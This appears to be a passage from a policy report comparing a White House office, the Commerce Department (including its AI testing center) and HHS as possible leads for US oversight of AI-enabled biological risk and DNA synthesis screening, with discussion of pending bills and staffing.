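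Under Bice's text, the new office could convene agencies and press them to agree, but OMB would handle unresolved disputes. If the office and the committee could not agree on how to regulate a type of product, the director of OMB would negotiate an agreement and oversee any changes to the rules. The amendment shows what a member of Congress wanted, but it is not evidence that the House agreed, because offering text to the Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the House floor, does not make it part of the bill.

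### The pandemic office that Congress created

Congress has already tried to make White House leadership on biological risk permanent, after two decades in which each president rearranged the work. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, President George W. Bush appointed a special assistant for health and biodefense after the attacks of September 11, 2001. President Obama abolished that post after the 2009 influenza pandemic, named a temporary coordinator for Ebola in 2014 and later set up an NSC directorate for global health security and biodefense. President Trump eliminated the directorate in his first term and then needed a temporary coordinator for COVID-19. President Biden restored the directorate in 2021.

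At the end of 2022, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of a large spending law. The act created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) within the Executive Office of the President. The president appoints the director without Senate confirmation. The director advises the president on pandemic preparedness and response, coordinates federal work on both and looks for gaps in agencies' plans. The office has no power to regulate companies.

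OPPR opened in July 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force major general who later became the lead author of the CSIS report. It took over the federal response to COVID-19 and mpox, according to KFF Health News' *White House Opens Permanent Pandemic Preparedness Office* (2023). Nikki Romanik, who led the office with him, gives the fullest account of its work in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. The office led the domestic response to a new strain of mpox, Marburg virus and avian influenza. It also mapped spending on tests, drugs and vaccines across the federal government, which Romanik credits with shifting research money toward threats such as bird flu. Romanik is defending her own record, but the mapping is a fair example of work that no single department had reason to do.

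However, the new coordinating office did not replace the NSC directorate, and Congress did not decide which of the two White House teams would prevail if they disagreed. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense concluded that splitting the subject between them made the law harder to carry out than Congress had realized.

The statute did not protect the office from a president who doubted its value. In April 2024 Trump told *Time* that he would probably disband OPPR if he won (Axios, *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup*, 2024). The office emptied without a repeal of the law. According to Think Global Health, his administration inherited six staff members in January 2025, all had left by the end of June, and nobody had replaced the director.

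News reports at the time often named Gerald Parker as the new head of OPPR, and NOTUS still described him that way in 2026. Romanik says that appointment never took effect. By her account, Parker was the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, and he and a small remaining team covered the subject for the whole White House. His resignation in July 2025 left both OPPR and the NSC directorate empty, with no senior White House official responsible for pandemics, biosecurity or biodefense.

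The administration revived the office in the summer of 2026, as Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In early July it appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to lead OPPR on loan from HHS. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. Former officials praised both to NOTUS but doubted that two people could do the job. OPPR had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 by NOTUS's count, and more than 20 by Romanik's.

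A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together, and that Brenner was there to help with several ongoing outbreaks. This arrangement spreads pandemic preparedness across three councils and a statutory office, but nobody has said which of them is in charge.

The statute did make the revival easier, because the president could fill an existing office in days, with its legal mandate already in place, and needed nothing from Congress. But the law could not make a president hire people or listen to them.

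### The staff losses of 2025 and 2026

OPPR was part of a larger team. The Washington Post reported in August 2026 (in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer) that the Biden White House had built up a staff of as many as 30 people working on biological security. They gave senior officials scientific advice and coordinated the agencies' work. The group shrank quickly after Trump returned to office, and three former officials told the Post that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

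The administration filled some of the gap with short-term help. According to the former officials, the help included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time adviser from RAND, two CIA employees who knew little about biosecurity, and an Air Force physician who had earlier advised the White House's medical staff. People in such positions may be able to draft a memo, but they would find it harder to persuade a department to give up money or to judge classified evidence about a foreign weapons program.

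Most of these accounts come from people who served in the offices that shrank, many of them anonymous, and they have reason to value those offices. But the main facts agree across separate news reports. A former official also told NOTUS that the administration's new research policies were late because the people working on them at the NSC and OSTP kept changing. That supports the view that a shortage of people delayed the rules on DNA screening and dangerous research more than disagreement among agencies did.

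Supporters see the losses as proof that the country needs a strong White House office. For example, *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (Atlantic Council, September 2026) recommends restoring White House capacity and updating the national strategies before the next crisis. On this view, the administration can repair the damage itself, without a new agency.

The same facts can also support an argument against a White House office. OSTP is a White House office, and it led the work on the overdue policies. Its closeness to the president did not make up for its lack of staff. Friedrichs and colleagues also describe deep cuts, proposed or begun in 2025, at the National Institutes of Health and at the federal office that develops emergency drugs and vaccines. But those agencies still had laboratories, contracts and permanent employees afterward. The White House pandemic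 office lost its entire staff in about five months, mostly because a new president did not replace people who left.

### The drug policy office and the cyber director

Congress can strengthen a coordinator's job by statute, as it has at two other White House offices. The Office of National Drug Control Policy, created in 1988, has the stronger budget power of the two. Its Senate-confirmed director sees each relevant agency's drug-control request before OMB does and certifies whether it is large enough to carry out the national drug strategy. If the request is too small, the director states in writing what the agency should add, and the agency must include that amount in its submission to OMB.

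The director cannot force the president to accept the higher figure or Congress to provide it. But certification puts the disagreement on record and obliges a department to defend its choice. In 1997 the office's director, Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Defense Department's drug budget because he thought it was too low. His refusal turned an internal budget decision into a public dispute with a much larger department.

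A biological lead with this power could help NIST, which has to verify DNA screening tools without assured funding. The lead could refuse to certify a Commerce Department budget request that left out the money, and Commerce would have to add the money before sending the request to OMB. None of the three designs clearly grants this power. The commission's National Security Advisor would guide requests, the CSIS office's authority is not precisely defined, and Bice's director could only advise.

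Budget power over one subject does not guarantee results. Drug overdose deaths passed 100,000 a year in 2021, more than three decades after Congress created the drug policy office. Many causes of those deaths lie outside any federal budget, so the figure is weak evidence about whether certification works. Still, it suggests that Congress should expect better-matched spending from such a power but should not count on it to prevent harm.

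The Office of the National Cyber Director is closer in subject. Congress created it in 2021 as the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy, and the Senate confirms its director. The director reviews agencies' cyber budgets but cannot certify or reject them. In 2026 the office also took on much of the administration's AI policy. Sean Cairncross, then the director, helped lead the response to Anthropic's Mythos model and carried out the June order on government access to new models, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

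President Trump removed Cairncross in November 2026. A person familiar with the decision told the Journal that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, and that replacing him was one of the first tasks of the new White House chief of staff, Stephen Miller. Cairncross had also clashed with colleagues and technology executives over how to increase oversight of AI models without burdensome rules. Senate confirmation gave him standing, but his influence lasted only as long as the president backed him.

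His departure also showed a drawback of requiring Senate confirmation. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him, but she cannot act as director until the Senate confirms her. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in. Clayton also chairs the administration's Super Intelligence Force, so the cyber office's temporary head has at least two other large jobs.

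The White House announced that month that it would reorganize its cyber policy and operations teams under the NSC and the Homeland Security Council and bring the cyber director's office into the new structure. According to a wire report in EdexLive, the White House's reason is better integration across government programs. The report gives no completion date. The reorganization may work well, since the cyber director could have more influence inside the main security councils than outside them. But an office that Congress set up to have its own voice will now work within a structure that the president designs. The same could happen to a statutory biotechnology or biosecurity office within a few years of its creation.

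### What a White House office could not do

A White House lead in any of these forms would coordinate agencies but have no power over private DNA suppliers or AI developers. It could ask Commerce or HHS to use its existing powers, and could draft a bill where neither department has the power needed. It would therefore help most with tasks that agencies can do but have neglected, and least with privately funded research and synthesis.

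The office would also have little capacity of its own. A staff of 15 or 30 can read test results, but it cannot run the tests, sequence samples or inspect laboratories. Bice would let the coordination office borrow people and facilities from other agencies only "with their consent." Many NSC staff are on loan from departments and return after a year or two, which makes it hard to build up knowledge of a fast-changing technology.

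Emergencies would also compete for the staff's attention. An office responsible for every biological threat has to put a spreading outbreak ahead of an AI model that might cause one later, as Brenner's assignment in 2026 suggests. Junaid Nabi, a physician who writes on national security, objects to combining natural outbreaks and deliberately engineered agents at all. In *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026), he argues that they need different detection methods and drugs, and that attacks also require a way to identify the attacker. He contrasts roughly $20 billion for pandemic preparedness in fiscal year 2024 with a proposed 35 percent cut to CAISI for 2026. He agrees that biodefense is fragmented, but would give new powers to existing security agencies instead of the White House.

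Mauroni, in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, also faults the CSIS report for counting natural disease, accidents and attacks together as biological threats. Supporters of a broad office can reasonably answer that nobody knows at the start of an outbreak whether it is natural, and that the same hospitals and laboratories respond in either case. This answer is stronger for detection and response than for earlier steps such as testing an AI model or checking a DNA order, which have little in common with fighting Ebola. A broad office would need staff who work only on those earlier steps.

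Congress would have trouble supervising a lead on the NSC staff. Presidents of both parties have treated the National Security Advisor and NSC staff as personal advisers and have usually declined to let them testify. A federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the NSC is not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so the public cannot use that law to obtain its records. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024) suggests that committees call current and former national security advisors, OPPR directors and NSC senior directors to explain how the White House leads biodefense. Committees would find it easier to get testimony from the former officials. Outsiders have tried other ways to get information. In July 2026, the watchdog group American Oversight filed requests for records about White House pandemic planning and OPPR's leadership.

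A statute could reduce this problem by requiring Senate confirmation and regular public reports. Nominees usually promise at their hearings to testify when a committee asks, and senators can question their qualifications before they start. The drawbacks are delay, as the vacancy at the cyber office shows, and perhaps less trust from a president who wants private advice. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense asked for Senate confirmation of a new Pentagon official who would oversee biological, chemical and nuclear defense, but not of the deputy who would run biodefense for the whole government.

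## The case for the Department of Commerce

The Department of Commerce already employs people who test frontier models and write technical standards, has statutory power to restrict exports, and has worked with leading AI developers since 2024. A White House office would lack these advantages. Friedrichs and colleagues propose a biosafety and biosecurity body within the department, and the main Senate bill on DNA screening would make the commerce secretary a regulator.

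Supporters think these functions would work better together. Suppose the department's testers find that a new biological design tool produces sequences that screening software misses. Their colleagues at NIST who test that software could start on a fix, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency, could consider whether exporting the tool should require a license. All of them answer to the commerce secretary, so they wouldn't need to negotiate across departments.

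The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has made the most detailed argument for Commerce leading the biological part of this work. In *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) urged the Trump administration to keep Commerce's testing body as a central hub for evaluating biological risk. AI companies had told the center that they wanted the government to say which biological dangers to test for, and companies without their own biosecurity experts struggled to work this out. The response proposed that the government develop reliable tests and then turn them into standards that outside evaluators could apply. It based this approach on DNA synthesis, where federal guidance had helped suppliers decide what to look for. The tests would focus on a few capabilities that could lead to the worst outcomes and leave most biological research alone.

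### The testing center

They wanted to keep the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created within NIST in 2023. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping "safety." MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports that the center's duties still included making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The bills written before then call it CAISI.

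In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with developers and explained how its tests work. Developers often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do when they don't refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, which is useful in biology because some test questions may be sensitive. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

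Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the center is at biology. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including biological tasks for both models. The May 2026 announcement did not break the 40 evaluations down by subject. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but Congress has little public evidence that it did.

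The center is also small. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer counts half of a two-year federal loan as well, for a total of about $15 million, and estimates that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. OSTP Director Michael Kratsios told a House committee in July that CAISI could use more resources, because the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies. It has still attracted some of them, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI.

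Commerce's control over CAISI weakened during 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the president's new AI order. The White House also had CAISI take down the May announcement.

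In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan for three of the center's senior officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. A month later ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said officials at the center had instructions to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring the center more influence and money. Either way, if the lead were based at Commerce, the department's best testers could be taking instructions from someone else.

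### What Commerce can compel

CAISI cannot compel a developer to submit a model or to follow its advice. The June 2026 order on AI models set up a second voluntary channel but did not change that.

That order also had an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), lead the evaluation of commercial AI. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls this significant. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Commerce has a say through NIST in setting the threshold for review, but the list of officials whom the NSA director consults before applying it does not mention Commerce. Ropes & Gray expects that companies may come to treat the voluntary process as an obligation. If they do, they will defer more to the NSA than to CAISI.

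A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte of California, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved it in late June. The bill would provide $20 million a year and order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Obernolte believes CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. The bill would make it harder for a later president to close CAISI, and that stability might help with hiring, but a developer could still refuse to hand over a model. By mid-September, none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

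Commerce's power over AI companies comes from export controls, which it used in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. Two weeks later Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

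The department had therefore used a power over exports to take a commercial product away from Americans too. Its concern was hacking, but it could try the same approach with a biological danger. The export regulations already require a license for items that the exporter knows will contribute to a biological weapons program anywhere in the world. That provision would suit such a case better than the one on foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited.

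Whether a court would uphold the approach is uncertain. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown explains that Commerce had never before claimed control over a model itself, as distinct from its code or its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members of Congress think it lacks that power now.

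Even if the legal theory holds, export controls are poorly suited to this job. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls them a blunt tool, designed for goods and information that cross a border. Export rules generally exempt already-published software, and many biological design tools are free to download. The rules would also do nothing about an American who misuses an American model at home, unless the company again concluded that it had to block everyone. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, objects that when Commerce acts by letter to one company, nobody else can comment first, yet each letter becomes a precedent for the next.

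The Anthropic case is also weak evidence that Commerce's experts would guide such decisions. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected what happened. According to Transformer, presidential advisers and business leaders competed to influence the decision, and Lutnick had less influence than some of the others.

### What S. 3741 would add

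The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would give Commerce authority over private DNA suppliers. Under section 4, the secretary would have one year to issue binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. That wording covers foreign suppliers with American customers, although the government would find it harder to collect damages from a company with no assets in the country.

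| Job | Who would do it | What section 4 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Suppliers | Check orders against an official list, verify who customers are and whether they are legitimate, and share data that would reveal an order split among several suppliers |
| Listing dangerous sequences | Commerce secretary, after consulting other agencies, industry and scientists | Take suggestions from the public, review the list regularly and add urgent entries provisionally |
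| Checking compliance | Commerce secretary | Audit suppliers, try to deceive them at random intervals, and withdraw approval from those that keep failing after a grace period |
| Technical methods | NIST | Test screening tools, develop ways to judge new sequences, and study models that predict what a sequence does |
| Penalties | Attorney general, through the courts | Seek court orders to stop violations, and damages of up to $500,000 from an individual or $750,000 from an organization |
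| Updating the rules | Commerce secretary | Review and update them at least every two years |

Recipients of federal funds could buy only from suppliers that comply. To limit the burden on research, suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with good records, and the rules would exempt clearly harmless products from the customer checks.

The bill would close the largest gap in the November 2026 screening policy by covering private buyers and their suppliers. It is less clear whether the bill would replace that policy. Its rules would replace earlier federal guidelines that are voluntary, but a university with federal grants can hardly treat the November policy as voluntary. Unless Congress clarified this, suppliers might have to satisfy two sets of tests.

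Commerce could withdraw a supplier's approval but could not fine the supplier, so enforcement would depend on the Justice Department. A large company could absorb damages of $750,000, but a court order to stop selling without screening would be a stronger deterrent. The bill authorizes no money for any of this, although NIST already has more screening work than it can fund. The bill's enforcement clause also mistakenly refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist.

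Within a year, section 5 would have NIST set up a "governance sandbox", a controlled setting where companies, scientists and officials could try out new biosecurity tools and new ways of overseeing them. NIST could rent facilities or borrow them from other agencies, and would report each year on which methods worked. The sandbox could help with dangers that no existing list covers, although section 5 does not oblige anyone to take part. For example, a company with a new design tool could let outsiders try to misuse it before the government wrote any rule.

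The bill does not mention artificial intelligence. It would make Commerce the regulator for synthesis, which is one step between a model's answer and an outbreak, but testing models would remain voluntary. The bill describes screening as a stopgap until the government has a comprehensive strategy, and section 6 leaves the wider question of who should oversee biological risk to an OSTP review.

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill on January 29, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate record). The Nuclear Threat Initiative endorsed it, and Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcomed it on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*. It had not become law by November 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in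 early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether regulation would spoil the testing

NIST writes standards and makes measurements. Companies cooperate with it partly because it does not usually penalize anyone. A developer that lends CAISI an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off is trusting the testers with information that could embarrass it or delay a product. If the testers could also impose penalties based on what they found, the developer's lawyers would probably advise it to share less.

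S. 3741 partly avoids this by having the secretary of commerce, rather than NIST, write the rules. The attorney general would enforce them in court, and NIST would supply the technical methods. NIST already works this way with shop scales and gas pumps. It publishes the technical requirements, and state governments adopt them into law and send out the inspectors. Commerce also has its own regulators. Its fisheries service writes binding catch limits, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has criminal investigators.

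The separation would not be complete, because NIST's tests would support the secretary's system for approving suppliers. A supplier that did badly on a test could lose its approval and end up in court. This probably matters little for DNA synthesis, because screening would be mandatory whether or not suppliers liked NIST, and an auditor can test a supplier by placing an order as any customer would.

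Testers depend far more on developers' goodwill when they test AI models. They need access before release, versions without safeguards, and often help from the developer's engineers. A law could require access, but a company could do only what the law required and still be unhelpful. Having a different office write the rules would therefore meet the objection for DNA suppliers but only partly for AI developers, unless the law also specified which test results NIST had to pass on to the regulator.

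Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed another solution in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. According to Transformer, it would also move the center out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and have it license the private auditors who examine models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but not follow its recommendations. Because CAISI would regulate the auditors, developers would have less reason to treat CAISI's own testers as enforcers.

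Even CAISI's allies in government have mostly not wanted it to become a regulator. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Obernolte described CAISI's evaluations as a toolbox for agencies that regulate particular industries, and that Kratsios said the center should concentrate on standards. But in biology, these evaluations are of limited use while no agency has the authority to apply them to a dangerous model.

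### Promoting the companies it would police

Commerce exists to help American business grow. When Lutnick renamed the testing center, he complained that others had used national security as a pretext for regulation, and he made the center the industry's main point of contact in the government. The center's duties include opposing foreign rules it considers burdensome to American technology. A lead agency with those instructions might hesitate to report that a popular model was too dangerous to sell.

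Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, traces the tension to the Biden years, when people from outside the industry already struggled to get their concerns into NIST's work. Her main subject is discrimination, and companies may have less at stake there than in a biological disaster. But Transformer reports that lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly out of concern that Commerce's growth mission could conflict with safety.

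Defenders can cite the June letter, in which Commerce forced one of the country's most valuable AI companies to withdraw its best products. A department fully captive to the industry would not have done that. But the restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed Commerce to reopen access. The episode is better evidence of the administration's alarm over hacking than of how Commerce would treat a biological risk that had not yet hurt anyone.

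The department has had a similar conflict in trade for decades, since one of its agencies promotes exports and another restricts them. That arrangement works better when the restricting agency has its own statute and staff, but S. 3741 creates no such agency for DNA screening. The secretary would write the rules, decide on exemptions and report to Congress every year. The only figure required in the report is the number of suppliers that have passed, so Congress would have to ask separately about those that failed. The main question behind proposals for an independent body is whether the government should house promotion and oversight in entirely separate agencies.

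### Pathogens and emergencies

Commerce already has experience with pathogens. Its Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of listed pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment, and NIST has worked on DNA screening standards for several years. Both jobs involve deciding what belongs on a list and how to check it, which is also most of what section 4 would require.

But running a list of dangerous sequences takes experts who can judge how a new virus might behave in people, and most of the government's are at HHS, the Agriculture Department and the Defense Department. The bill would have the secretary consult other agencies. That may be enough for routine updates, but it would slow Commerce down when researchers published an alarming sequence and the department had to decide within days whether to list it, even with the bill's provisional listings.

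Commerce is least equipped to act after an outbreak has begun. Its National Weather Service issues emergency warnings around the clock, but the department runs no hospitals, tracks no patients and buys no vaccines. Supporters can fairly reply that a regulator of AI models and DNA orders doesn't need these capabilities, and that HHS would continue to handle outbreaks. That is a good reason to give Commerce part of the job, but not to make it responsible for everything from AI models to outbreak response, because a commerce secretary cannot direct HHS.

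## The case for the Department of Health and Human Services

By law, the HHS secretary leads the federal medical response to public health emergencies, a duty the commerce secretary does not have. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, which set up much of the present response system, covers emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural," as quoted by the Paragon Health Institute, a free-market health policy group. If a virus designed with AI began to spread, HHS would have to find and treat patients before anyone knew who had made it.

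Supporters think the department that would handle an AI-enabled outbreak should also help prevent it. HHS has the government's largest group of pathogen experts, pays for much of the relevant research and helps run the select agent program, which already covers private laboratories. Its virologists and physicians can judge, as AI engineers usually cannot, whether a model's answer about a virus is dangerous or only repeats a textbook.

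Most advocates of a larger HHS role would give the department only part of the job. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), in its case for renewing the 2006 law, lists AI among the threats, alongside natural outbreaks, storms, attacks and accidents, but the center wanted Commerce to keep testing AI models. The Harvard report also proposes dividing the work, with a coordinating team at HHS and testing standards left to a body such as CAISI.

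### ASPR, the CDC and the NIH

Congress would have to choose an agency within HHS to lead the work, because the department's agencies have their own leaders, budgets and legal powers. Three of them are plausible candidates.

| | ASPR | CDC | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contribution | Emergency planning, medical teams, and the development and stockpiling of drugs and vaccines | Disease surveillance, laboratory testing and select agent inspections | Research funding and biosafety conditions on grants |
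| What it could do about an AI model | Judge which new threats the model makes more likely, and prepare treatments for them | Check whether existing tests would detect an agent the model helped design | Attach safety conditions to grants for building design tools, and restrict some of the data it hosts |
| What it could not do | Demand access to the model or delay its release | Control a design that exists only as a computer file | Bind a developer that takes no NIH money |

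The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the closest thing HHS has to a coordinator. ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) traces the agency's origins to the attacks of September 11, 2001, when some federal medical teams waited at staging areas because nobody had told them where to go. Congress created the post of assistant secretary in 2006 to give the federal medical response clearer direction.

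ASPR also contains BARDA, the office that pays companies to develop emergency drugs, vaccines and tests. The Global Health Technologies Coalition's *GHTC responds to request for information on PAHPA reauthorization* (2026) credits BARDA with advancing at least 127 COVID-19 products and six approved products for Ebola and related viruses. The coalition lobbies for this kind of work, but few other federal offices could claim a similar record. BARDA's experience would be useful against an engineered agent, especially if the office invested in treatments that work on whole families of viruses, but it would not stop a model from helping someone make the agent.

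The CDC would probably detect an outbreak first, although it relies on states for much of its information. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* describes a national network that integrates data from state-level systems, but the CDC generally cannot require states to report. The CDC has stronger authority over laboratories. In 2021 HHS added certain laboratory-made hybrids of two SARS coronaviruses to the select agent list without first taking public comment, so the list can change quickly once officials recognize a danger. However, the list covers physical agents and toxins, not AI models that can describe them.

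An HHS secretary might try to regulate AI models under the federal quarantine statute, which allows rules to prevent the spread of communicable disease. The Supreme Court made that difficult in August 2021, when it blocked the CDC's pandemic ban on evictions. The Court read the statute as covering measures directly related to disease, such as inspection and disinfection. A rule on AI models would be even further from those examples than the eviction ban was.

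The NIH can indirectly influence design tools because it runs GenBank, one of the main public collections of genetic sequences, and controls access to some more sensitive databases. It could tell grant recipients to keep certain data out of the tools they build. However, databases in Europe and Japan exchange sequences with GenBank daily, so the NIH could not withdraw what is already public.

### The bills that would assign work to HHS

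Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, have made the most direct attempts to give HHS a duty on AI and biology. In July 2023 they introduced two bills, one for a risk assessment and one for a strategy.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) would have required ASPR's assistant secretary to assess whether advances in AI, such as open-source models and large language models, could help someone develop new pathogens or biological or chemical weapons, intentionally or not. The assistant secretary would also have had to carry out "strategic initiatives or activities" on the subject. The bill would have allowed, but not required, these to include monitoring global catastrophic risks and summarizing the assessment in the National Health Security Strategy.

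The bill set no deadline, authorized no money and gave ASPR no access to unreleased models. ASPR would have depended on published research, other agencies and whatever developers chose to share. The bill-tracking site Congress Docket shows no action after the Senate referred the bill to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on July 19, 2023. Representatives Anna Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw sponsored a House version, which went to the Subcommittee on Health that month, according to LegiList. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

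Budd and Markey reintroduced the second bill in February 2025 as S. 501. U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025) would give the HHS secretary 180 days to send Congress a strategy against the misuse of AI. The secretary would have to consult developers of drugs and vaccines as well as people who understand AI. The strategy would have to:

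- set out a framework for public health preparedness and response;
- identify the secretary's own duties and goals, with ways to measure success;
- find gaps in public health capabilities and explain how to close them; and
- propose ways to reduce the risks from AI-assisted biological weapons and from viruses and bacteria designed to resist treatment.

S. 501 would also amend the statute defining the assistant secretary's job so that ASPR's coordinating role expressly covers the federal responses in the strategy. This is the closest any of these bills comes to making ASPR a lead. But it would add a subject to ASPR's existing role without giving it power over developers or other departments. The bill also calls for the strategy only once, although models may change a great deal in the time it takes to write it.

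Even so, the requirement for measurable goals is useful. HHS would have to tell Congress what it considers its share of the problem, and committees could later ask whether it had met its targets. As of June 2026, Congress Docket showed no action on S. 501 since its referral to committee. If the bill lapses with this Congress, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Senate that Democrats will control, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

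Congress has also struggled to renew the 2006 law itself. Its core authorities expired in 2023, although ASPR has continued to operate. On November 24, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Neal Dunn introduced a bill to renew them. The announcement from Trahan's office, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), emphasizes support for hospitals and local health departments, the national stockpile and coordination among federal agencies. Trahan and Jay Obernolte also wrote the House draft that would keep model evaluation at Commerce. Her two proposals would leave testing and medical preparedness in different departments.

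### The high-risk listing

The strongest evidence against an HHS lead comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. On January 27, 2022, GAO added HHS's leadership and coordination of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government operations. According to the Associated Press (2022), GAO's criticism extended to HHS's responsibilities for potential bioterror attacks. The listing carries no immediate penalty, but GAO uses it to alert Congress that a program needs special attention.

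GAO drew on more than a decade of audits when it added HHS's handling of public health emergencies to its High-Risk List. Healthcare IT News' *Congressional watchdog calls HHS approach to public health emergencies 'high risk'* reports that HHS had implemented only 33 of 115 recommendations and that 72 were outstanding. Of those 72, 49 related to COVID-19, so the pandemic does not explain all of the backlog. Government Executive's *The Government's Top Watchdog Has Added Pandemic Response to Its High-Risk List* (2022) lists unclear coordination between governments, poor data collection and unclear communication among the failings. By April 2023, GAO had made 155 recommendations, and HHS had yet to implement 91 of them (GAO 2023). The share outstanding had fallen slightly, from 63 to 59 percent.

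HHS was still on GAO's high-risk list in the latest edition, *High-Risk Series* (2025), published in February 2025. GAO rated this area for the first time in that edition, so the report shows no trend. It says the department must significantly improve its ability to lead and coordinate. In May 2025, GAO (2025) counted 35 open priority recommendations for HHS, some of them on emergency leadership. GAO updates the list every two years, and the next edition is due in early 2027.

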